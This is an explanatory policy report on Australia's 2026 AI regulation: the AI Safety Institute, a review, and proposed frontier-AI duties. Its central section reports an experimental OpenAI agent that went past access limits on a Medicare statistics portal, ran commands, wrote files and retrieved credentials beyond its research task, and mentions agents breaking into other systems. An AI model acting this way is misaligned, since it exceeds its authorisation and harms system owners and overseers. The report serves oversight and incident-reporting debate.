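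An even larger share, 90 per cent, said an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off. The UK institute describes itself as "a startup in government", whereas the Australian one recruits through ordinary public service procedures. These include rules on security and conflicts of interest, which matter for a body that may handle companies' secrets. The institute has still hired people from the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

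Ayres told the Senate hearing that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would get stronger over time. He also said that the British and Canadian institutes, like Australia's, are part of government departments. That comparison addresses concerns about the institute's independence better than concerns about its budget. A stronger defence of the small budget is that Australia does not need to repeat Britain's work. It can use Inspect for free, and the agreements it signed with Britain and Canada in May 2026 give it access to their testing methods and expertise.

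A small institute could then specialise. The blog hey.paris suggested testing how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and Australian rules, which foreign institutes have little reason to study. A respondent to the Good Ancestors survey proposed biological risks, because Australia has strong expertise in quarantine and agricultural disease. About $8 million a year could support good work on one or two subjects like these, but not regular tests of every major model for all the risks in the institute's job advertisements.

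### No legal power to demand access

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. Failure First predicted that, for the foreseeable future, the institute would be unable to examine the inside of frontier models without using their developers' infrastructure. A company could therefore decide which model the institute sees, for how long and with which tools.

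However, the leading institutes have also relied on agreements. By August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before release. The UK AI Security Institute has "priority access to top models" and has run tests with both companies that revealed dozens of weaknesses. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since outside experts may find faults their own staff missed. Companies may also speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. The Australian institute has its own memorandums with frontier AI companies, but it has less to offer in return than a larger, more experienced body.

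Agreements also depend on the politics of the day. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission included guarding against foreign regulation of US technology that the US government considered burdensome, which could one day include Australian rules. hey.paris concluded from this that Australia should establish its institute in law. Parliament could still abolish it, but only after a public debate and vote, whereas a minister or senior official can reorganise a branch of a department much more easily.

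In his July speech, Charlton compared AI in critical infrastructure to aircraft, which cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness. The comparison supports the institute's critics, because the institute can neither issue nor refuse such a certificate. Charlton answered that existing regulators would enforce the law, with new powers where necessary, and that this would produce "faster rules". Albanese announced the plan for mandatory standards on 15 July, and on 10 November he set out safeguards that AI companies would have to follow. These would include independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). If the institute takes part in those checks, it may gain a legal route to information it now has to negotiate for.

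### Present harms and frontier risks

Charlton divided AI safety into near-term and longer-term risks. The near-term risks include chatbots that are unsafe for children, faulty medical devices, harmful surveillance at work and unfair automated decisions about welfare. The longer-term risks include agents that act with less human oversight, AI help with biological weapons, mass persuasion and systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. He said good policy should consider both. According to Weatherall, Conroy has also outlined plans to cover both, with attention to the harms that affect marginalised people most.

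The objection is that a small institute may do neither job well. Charlton himself said that the two horizons demand different "institutional capability". Someone who understands how welfare decisions go wrong probably can't build a test of a model's hacking skills. Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors Policy, argued in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that dangerous capabilities and loss of control are national security issues. Sadler also suggested that Australia follow Britain in putting "security" in the institute's name.

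Of the professionals in the Good Ancestors survey, 58.2 per cent wanted the institute to work on both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Another 30.6 per cent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11.2 per cent on the broader harms. There are practical reasons for a mixed remit. Scams, deepfakes and chatbots that isolate teenagers already affect Australians, and the regulators who deal with them need technical advice. Some tests also serve both purposes. For example, testing whether a stranger can trick a bank's AI agent into leaking customers' data is useful to the bank now, and the same weakness would be more dangerous in a more capable agent.

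The case for covering both frontier AI and present harms is stronger for the institute's advice than for its testing. Regulators already have legal powers and experience in online safety, privacy and medical devices, but none has frontier testing as its main job. The institute has one evaluation team, so it would probably add most by using that team mainly on frontier models, while its two teams that work with agencies and regulators help those bodies deal with present harms.

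## The OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website while it was researching government spending on skin medicines. Nobody in the Australian government noticed, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of the breach 12 weeks later from an OpenAI email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the federal government's computer systems. The agent did not reach patient records, but the breach led to a review of how the government handles such incidents.

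### What the agent reached

OpenAI trains and evaluates its models on research questions like those users ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account that the agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

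The agent had difficulty finding the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with totals for health spending and subsidised medicines. There it went past the limits on public access and searched the system behind the website for the same figures. This happened at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

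According to OpenAI, the agent ran commands, wrote files to the system and retrieved internal files, source code, aggregate statistics and credentials (passwords or keys that admit a user or program). It did not retrieve any individual's records. Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

OpenAI's first email to Services Australia said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. Stolen credentials can be more dangerous than stolen statistics because an intruder may be able to use them to enter other systems. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network.

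OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian government sites:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime map and obtained settings, logs and other technical data, but no individual crime records.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
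- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the material that agents downloaded appears to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed.

OpenAI judged that the last case did not meet its own threshold for disclosure, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The four cases therefore differ widely in seriousness, and only the Medicare one is clearly a break-in.

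### How the news reached the government

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while investigating another one. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then began searching billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August.

Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September to discuss working together on advanced AI. OpenAI already knew of the breach, but Marles says it did not come up, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Medicare Breach When Altman Met Australian Minister* (2026). OpenAI notified Services Australia nine days after the meeting.

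The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament in November. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox. On Monday they began testing whether the vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday 15 September they confirmed that it was. The Prime Minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the federal response to major cyber incidents, first heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

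Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Government staff also worried that the company would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

While in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Albanese spoke by phone with Altman, who was also in the city and had joined other AI executives in asking the UN for regulation. Albanese then told reporters about the breach on 23 September (24 September in Australia). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). By then the government had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

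The public thus learned of the breach 97 days after it happened:

| Period | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news had not reached the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The Prime Minister's office knew but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

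A legal duty to report incidents could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI spent investigating, but it could not by itself have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet found the incident. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email.

### OpenAI's apology and the government's complaint

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, a post dated 28 September 2026, writing, "We also should have handled our response better." It said it had waited after mid-August to investigate and give the government a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The error about credentials weakens this explanation, because the first notice was still inaccurate after four weeks of investigation.

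Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to the parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform the people affected "even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

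The government objected to OpenAI's choice of inbox as well as the delay. Services Australia had set up that address to receive security warnings, so OpenAI had some reason to use it. But such inboxes are mainly for outsiders who have noticed a weakness, and OpenAI was reporting that its own system had already used one. OpenAI could have contacted the government directly, since its chief executive had just met the deputy prime minister. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

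OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models work from stored copies of web pages. It also said its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. Blocking access is probably more reliable than monitoring, because it does not require anyone to recognise bad behaviour in time. The company also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

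Past incidents are hard to find afterwards. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for them. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

### Whether OpenAI broke the law

When Albanese disclosed the breach, he said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. By 10 November the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties. When reporters asked Albanese that day whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The absence of charges does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law,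 because prosecutors can decline a case for many reasons.

The main obstacle to a prosecution is probably intent. Hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. OpenAI gave the agent an ordinary research question, and there is no evidence that an employee told it to enter the system or knew at the time that it had. Marles criticised the company by saying of the agent's conduct, "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to," but the same facts would help OpenAI in court.

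Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His remark suggests that the government thinks current law may allow that argument. The government has asked officials to consider new offences.

### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the rapid review that the government commissioned in September. It worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian institute and Services Australia. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, the review was to assess whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to prepare for and respond to a cyber incident involving AI.

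The review was not independent, because Services Australia and the Signals Directorate both helped with the assessment. Services Australia had run the vulnerable portal and taken a day and a half to read the email, and the government also wanted to know why its security agencies had not detected the breach. The review's criticisms of government therefore deserve more weight than its praise.

The government published the 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for reasons of national security. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in ...". The government later released the full report, which is more qualified than his statement.

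The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, but that the company had since cooperated constructively. It wanted "major improvements in incident reporting from AI companies", and its recommendations included a possible reporting duty and closer ties with developers.

It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were well designed and tested for malicious hacking but not for recognising a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this was one, so they did not initially consider its wider consequences for policy and regulation.

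The emails from Services Australia show how this could happen. Its security staff received a report of a vulnerability, confirmed it and began to repair the system, while telling other executives in the agency about "a potential vulnerability". Those steps are sensible when the main task is to close a security hole. A team dealing with a hacker would also ask who the intruder was, what they wanted and whether they still had access. OpenAI had identified itself as the agent's owner and reported no access to personal information and no continuing access, so the incident could look almost finished.

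The security team's job did not cover the more important questions: why the model had ignored its limits, whether other models might do the same, whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether ministers should confront the company. The Australian institute was well placed to help with the questions about the model, but it was among the bodies that did not learn of the incident for nine days.

The department therefore called for faster information-sharing between technical agencies, the agencies that support them and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that decision-makers are alerted to incidents of significant public interest even if the technical damage is small. It also wanted the agencies that lead responses to other kinds of crisis to reassess their plans, because AI could change how likely and severe those crises are. For example, a body that plans for power failures might need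 to consider an AI agent that disrupts the grid without anyone intending it.

On cyber defence, the department recommended that agencies:

- keep up basic security and make more use of AI to defend their systems
- study how AI-enabled and autonomous threats may choose targets and routes of attack
- replace old technology
- connect fewer systems to the internet where possible
- continue to move data into secure, centralised environments.

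The advice about targets applies to the Medicare portal. Criminals usually target systems for money or secrets, and a website of spending totals offers little of either. The agent went there because the site might have held the answer to its question. Agencies that protect systems only according to the value of their data could overlook the risk from AI agents like this one.

Earlier in 2026, the government told agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, iTnews reported. Greater use of AI is a change of emphasis but is compatible with that advice, because defensive tools need not use frontier models. In October the government took down several websites for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. This suggests that agencies could find some weaknesses before outsiders do by searching their own code with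 AI.

Closing sites like the Medicare portal, which academics relied on, leaves fewer systems connected to the internet but makes public statistics harder to use. Centralised data is easier to guard, but an intruder who gets in may reach more of it.

In September, the Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) also issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing the danger and using AI securely. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. Most of the threats the centre describes on its website, such as phishing, ransomware and malicious insiders, begin with a person who means harm. The alert treats misalignment as a practical security problem for organisations, including those that did not choose to use the AI system involved.

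### A minor breach or an early warning

Critics of new AI rules can argue that the government is using a small breach to justify large changes. Albanese himself called the breach's direct implications "minor", and Kwon told the committee it was "not super-sophisticated". Marles compared the agent to someone who had climbed a fence that was not particularly high. Better website security might have prevented the breach without any new AI law.

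The weakness at Services Australia was also unsurprising, because in June 2024 the national auditor had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the agency was poorly placed to keep its services running or recover after a major breach. On this view, the government should fix its own systems before regulating other people's.

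The timing suggests that ministers found the breach useful. The plan for mandatory standards came two months before OpenAI's email, so the breach did not cause it. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the government also cited the breach to support its decision on 21 September to join more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier AI models. The government may still be right about what the breach means, even if it used the breach for political purposes.

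The breach can be treated as a warning regardless of how much harm it did. The portal held totals rather than patient files, so an intruder could find little personal information, but an agent that behaved the same way on a system with medical histories could have caused a serious privacy breach. OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the agent, Services Australia did not detect it, and notice of the breach then took nine days to reach the people responsible for AI safety and national coordination. Website security would have addressed only some of these failures.

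The portal incident was one of several. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its own agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, some of which may have been trivial. Even so, the incidents show that agents had exceeded their instructions often enough for companies and governments to plan for it.

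The early-warning interpretation is therefore more convincing. The breach is good evidence that Australia needs prompt reporting, stronger controls on agents during testing and faster coordination inside government, but it is little evidence on whether the country needs rules for other dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons.

The breach also shows a limit of testing models only when companies release them. Rebecca Johnson, who researches AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, called after the breach for tests that follow an agent's steps, which could reveal a habit of working around barriers. But OpenAI never meant to release this model, so it would not have gone through a pre-release test. To prevent a similar breach, Australian rules would have to cover how companies use models in their own research, which happens mostly overseas, where Australian officials have the least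 visibility.

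## The Australian Standards for AI and the proposed safety regulator

The Australian Standards for AI are planned legal duties for companies that build AI or run large data centres. None is law yet. Albanese announced them on 15 July 2026, seven months after the National AI Plan, which relied on existing law. At first they dealt mainly with electricity, water and copyright. On 10 November, after the Medicare breach, he added safety duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them.

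### Data centres and the Office of AI

In his July speech Albanese compared AI with social media. He said Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 had seemed radical when he announced it in 2024, but more than 20 countries had since adopted age restrictions or begun to. He wanted to set rules for AI at an earlier stage, before companies had "built whatever they want, wherever they want". The comparison supports acting early, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to require, because an age limit is one rule for one kind of company and the standards have to cover novelists as well as power stations and water pipes.

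In March 2026 the government had published expectations for large data centres. The standards would make them mandatory and put them in one national framework. Companies would have to:

- underwrite new power supply, which means committing money so that someone can build it
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- reduce their power use when the grid needs it
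- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to generate the same amount. It would produce a large surplus at noon and nothing at night, so the company could meet a yearly target and still depend on other power stations every evening. Albanese therefore also wants data centres to pay for "firming", such as batteries that supply power when the sun and wind do not. He did not specify whether companies would have to balance their use over a year, a day or an hour, and the strictness of the energy rule will depend on that period.

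In return, companies would get faster approvals and a simpler way to prove that they comply. Their projects currently involve every level of government, so Albanese said he would seek agreement from state and territory leaders at National Cabinet in August. Without their cooperation, a federal law could add another set of rules to the ones companies already face.

The Office of AI opened on the day of the speech to coordinate the design of the standards. Albanese compared it to the coordinated approaches that earlier governments developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, Matulionyte (2026) described the office and the standards as key to the government's plans.

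Those plans barely covered the safety of frontier models. Albanese spoke of chatbots that harm children, propaganda by extremists and foreign states, and AI in defence. He did not mention model evaluations, incident reporting or the Australian AI Safety Institute, which had opened six weeks earlier. The government's media release listed safety among the requirements that would become easier to verify, but gave no detail. Albanese was mostly concerned that Australia would come to depend on foreign companies or miss out on their investment.

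### Artists' control over training data

Albanese promised that Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists would keep control of their work. He said no company should use it to train AI "without the artist's control", including control over the price, and called anything less theft. The Attorney-General is consulting on how to write this into law.

Two law firms described the promise differently. In *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, Gadens presented it as a ban on training without the creator's consent, and thought it could amount to some of the strongest protections in the world. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) more cautiously described it as a signal of potential reforms. A rule requiring consent would let a novelist stop a company from using her books at all, whereas a payment scheme might only entitle her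 to a fee, perhaps at a rate that somebody else sets. Albanese's reference to price suggests something closer to consent.

Either version would be hard to enforce, because companies train most frontier models overseas. Copyright law is largely territorial, so American courts generally decide disputes about copying a book onto an American server. The novelist may also be unable to prove that a company used her book. If the new rules applied only to training in Australia, companies could avoid them by training elsewhere, and artists would gain nothing. Parliament could instead require every developer that sells a model in Australia to show that it obtained its data fairly. That would protect artists better, but some companies might withhold their models.

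### Consumer safety priorities

On 20 July the government published its consumer safety priorities for AI. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) lists the planned digital duty of care for online services first. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for competition, would examine how consumer law can address AI risks, according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, would develop a framework for automated decisions in government agencies. The priorities also included privacy and workplace safety, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities*.

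Much of this work had already begun. Ministers said in their joint statement that the priorities would "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts". The priorities would do little for a job applicant rejected by a supermarket's CV-screening tool, because consumer law mainly protects people who buy things and Rowland's framework covers only government agencies. They were also not aimed at frontier risks such as hacking or help with biological weapons.

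### The parliamentary committee

Parliament appointed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, when the Medicare breach was still unknown in Canberra. The breach then became a large part of its work. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It recommended that the government:

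- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
- require companies to give security agencies early access to new models if they want to train models in Australia
- immediately review the protection of its own data
- review copyright settings
- set up a continuing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new AI regulation.

One senator worried about political interference in the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter. If ministers influenced it, its similarity to the measures they announced four weeks later is weaker evidence that the committee reached the same view independently. Even so, placing experts inside companies goes further than anything the government has announced.

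The committee issued its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, in late November. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee recommended a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and payment for creators whose work trains models, with penalties for companies that do not comply. It also recommended that employers consult workers before introducing AI, after hearing that staff often feel managers impose it on them. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The government does not have to accept any of these recommendations.

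### Six duties for frontier AI companies

Under the plan of 10 November, a company that develops frontier AI would have six duties if it wanted to operate in Australia. As listed in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), it would have to:

- maintain security controls while developing a model and after deploying it
- manage the serious risks that its models create
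- allow independent assessments of its models
- report incidents quickly
- publish a safety and security framework
- meet updated standards as the technology changes.

Information Age reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that broke its safety and security obligations, refused an independent check or failed to quickly tell the government about a cyber incident.

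The first duty would cover internal models, like the one behind the Medicare breach, which a rule for products on sale would miss. Controls during development could include keeping research agents off the live internet and protecting models from theft. However, a company might argue that Australia has no authority over research in California.

A safety and security framework is a document in which a company explains how it will identify dangers and what it will do about them. Publishing it would let outsiders compare the company's promises with its conduct. But a company that writes its own framework can promise very little. Parliament could reduce this problem by specifying what every framework must cover. The Productivity Commission's objection to the guardrails also applies, because a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Independent assessments would help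 with this, since they examine the model itself.

The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. Until now it has depended on companies' cooperation, so a legal duty to allow checks would be the largest change in its position since it opened. The duty would be less useful if companies could meet it by offering only the public version of a model. The institute would need deeper access, which it now has to negotiate, to find out what a model can do without its safeguards.

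The institute would also need enough staff, who will be difficult to hire on its small budget. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear skill requirements for people who test high-risk models or investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralston. The institute could use results from the UK AI Security Institute or hire outside testers, but it would still need experts who could judge whether that work was good enough to support a penalty.

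The regulator and the institute would be separate but work together. Companies may become more guarded with the institute if its findings go to a body that can fine them. The government could limit this effect by allowing the regulator to use formal assessments as evidence, but not voluntary research.

The committee's proposal to put experts inside companies would address a different weakness, which is that an assessment covers only one model at one time. A resident expert could watch experiments on unreleased models and hear about failures from the people who saw them. But the expert might grow too sympathetic to colleagues, a familiar problem among inspectors who spend years with one company. Most frontier research happens in the United States, so Australia would probably need the companies' consent, and perhaps that of the US government, to place anyone there.

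The sixth duty would let officials change the standards without a new Act of Parliament. This fits Albanese's wish in July for rules with "the flexibility to keep pace with change". But companies would accept obligations without knowing what they will be in a few years. Parliament can usually veto regulations, so it would have some control if the government made the updates as regulations.

### What companies would have to report, and when

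The government has announced a reporting duty, but its scope is uncertain. The Straits Times described it as mandatory reporting of AI security breaches. In its rapid review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" with a wider scope, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents involving agents.

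A duty limited to security breaches would have covered the Medicare incident, but perhaps not the agents' failed attempts to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The wider version could cover both, as well as cases where a model deceived its developer's testers without affecting anyone outside the company. Governments are unlikely to hear of such cases otherwise, and reports of them could give early warning of harm. But these cases are harder to define, because AI models make mistakes all the time and the law would have to distinguish ordinary errors from behaviour serious enough to report.

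The effect of a deadline depends on when it starts. If a 72-hour limit had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had by then documented the Medicare breach, the government would have heard 26 days sooner. If it had started only once the company was sure of all the facts, it might have made no difference, because OpenAI said it had spent those weeks investigating. A law could solve this by requiring a short first notice and a fuller report later. It could also name one office to receive both, so that a warning is not left in an inbox for security tips.

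Too many reports could hide the important ones, so the government could ask for immediate notice of serious cases and a periodic summary of the rest. Reports also need protection, since they may describe unfixed weaknesses or contain personal information from users' chatbot conversations. Without limits on who may see that information, a safety rule could give security agencies a new source of private data.

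The department also suggested closer cooperation with developers, including work with OpenAI's Australian task force and possible secondments and technical placements with frontier companies. Officials who understand how a company works would find its incident reports easier to interpret. But they may become reluctant to penalise a company whose goodwill they need or where they hope to work later. This is another reason to keep the regulator separate from the officials who manage relationships with developers.

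### The proposed "failure to prevent" offence

The rapid review also recommended that the government consider changes to criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". These penalties might apply, for example, to a company that deliberately hid a serious incident.

The other option is a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit it if it had developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the model to do what it did, which was probably the main obstacle to charging OpenAI. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

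In a case like the Medicare breach, a court would probably start with the unauthorised access. It would have to decide whether copying files and credentials was harmful even though the agent took no personal records. It would then examine the company's precautions. Prosecutors could point out that OpenAI gave the agent live internet access while using a model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI could reply that it had no reason to expect a break-in from a harmless question about skin medicines. That reply would be less convincing now that several companies have reported similar incidents. The offence would not cover the June breach unless Parliament made it retrospective, which it rarely does in criminal law.

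Opponents could argue that the offence would punish companies for behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent. The reasonable-steps requirement partly addresses this objection, because a company that took good precautions would be innocent even if they failed. It would be hard to say what counts as reasonable while methods change every few months, but a company that had met all six duties in the standards would have a good argument that it had acted reasonably.

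A harder problem is that the offence could discourage the reporting the government wants. Services Australia might never have found the breach if OpenAI had not told it. A company that feared prosecution might search its old records less thoroughly, or let its lawyers delay each notice. Parliament could reduce this risk by limiting how a prompt report can be used as evidence against the company that made it, while keeping severe penalties for concealment.

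The case for criminal liability is that companies compete to release more capable models quickly and may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wanted regulation to create safety incentives as strong as those market pressures. Penalties for concealment would create such incentives with less risk of discouraging honest reporting than the broader offence, so they are probably the better place to start.

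### What the government has and has not decided

The government says it has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and begun work on them. Several are only to "consider" or "explore" a measure, so accepting those commits the government to studying the measure, not to adopting it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre duties on power and water | Announced in July, with legislation planned for early 2027 | Over what period a centre must balance its energy |
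| Artists' control over training | Promised in July, with consultation under way | Whether artists can refuse, and whether the rule covers training overseas |
| Six duties for frontier companies | Announced in November | Which companies they cover |
| Safety regulator | Announced in November | How large its fines can be |
| Rapid incident notification | Announced in November | The deadline, and whether it covers misaligned behaviour |
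| Criminal penalties, including "failure to prevent" | To be considered | Whether to create them at all |
| The committee's recommendations | With the government | Which ones it will accept |

The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, EconoTimes reported. A court could not easily apply that definition because it does not specify how close to the best a model must be, or whether a company leaves the group when competitors overtake it. A limit based on computing power would be clearer, but developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it. Basing the limit on dangerous abilities would better match the law's aim, but a model would have to be tested to find out whether the law required testing it. Parliament could combine the two by using computing power to decide which models need testing and the test results to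 decide which duties apply.

The definition also has to deal with open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can assess such a model before publishing it, but cannot recall it or monitor every copy. If an Australian firm retrains a downloaded model and removes its safeguards, it is unclear which company would be responsible for the risks.

The size of the fines will matter as much as the definition. The largest AI companies could easily pay a few million dollars. The Privacy Act is one possible model. Its maximum fine for a serious breach by a company is $50 million, or more if the company gained enough from the breach or had a large enough turnover. But even a fine that large is useful only if Australia can collect it. The regulator could pursue a company's local subsidiary or assets, but a developer that serves Australians entirely from overseas might ignore the fine.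 Australia would then need the power to restrict the company's sales, which would also hurt the businesses and agencies that use its models.

### Reactions

OpenAI supports part of the plan. Kwon told the committee in October that the company would back mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach, Xinhua reported. OpenAI had just apologised for reporting that breach late, so opposing mandatory reporting would have been awkward. A legal duty would also bind its competitors. Kwon spoke a month before the government announced its penalties, so his support does not show that OpenAI accepts the rest of the plan.

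Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reports that other technology companies called the committee's final report a solid start, provided the government acts on it. Charlie Farah of Qlik, a data software company, welcomed the report's attention to data governance. The article also quotes the accounting software firm Xero and the security firm Huntress. Businesses like these would probably fall outside the duties for frontier developers, so their approval is weak evidence about the burden on the companies that would have to comply. The government has not published a cost estimate.

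The opposition Liberal Party has a role because Labor does not have a Senate majority. Senator Jonno Duniam, the Liberal co-chair of the committee, said copyright holders need control over the use of their work and should "of course be compensated for that". Albanese's position is similar, so the parties may be able to agree on copyright. The committee's support for independent checks suggests they could also agree on safety, although its reports do not bind either party.

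Others think the two parties are already too close to the industry. David Pocock, the independent senator who had questioned the institute's budget, accused both parties of putting AI ahead of the community, according to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. In October The Point's *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece on a site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, asked whether the inquiry was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". The committee's work partly supports both views. It wanted outside experts inside AI companies and penalties for using creative work without payment, which the industry is unlikely to have requested. It also supported more data centres and frontier training in Australia, which would suit the companies.

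For people concerned about civil liberties, the largest gap in the standards is probably that the six new duties cover only frontier developers. The guardrails of 2024 would have covered a supermarket's recruitment software as well as the model behind it. The narrower scope largely answers the Productivity Commission's complaint about overlap, because few existing laws regulate how a company develops and tests a frontier model. But Digital Rights Watch opposed a pause on the guardrails in 2025 out of concern for Australians' rights, and under the new duties rejected job applicants would not get the notice or the right to challenge a decision that the guardrails included.

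## Australia's rules beside those of the EU, the US, the UK and Asian countries

The duties Australia plans for frontier AI companies resemble those in laws that other governments have already passed. The European Union has had the power to fine frontier developers since August 2026, a Californian law has been in force since January, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Yet Albanese told reporters that "Australia is the first mover in this space" when he announced the proposed regulator on 10 November, according to ABC News. The foreign laws do have a serious gap, because none of them clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

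### The EU AI Act

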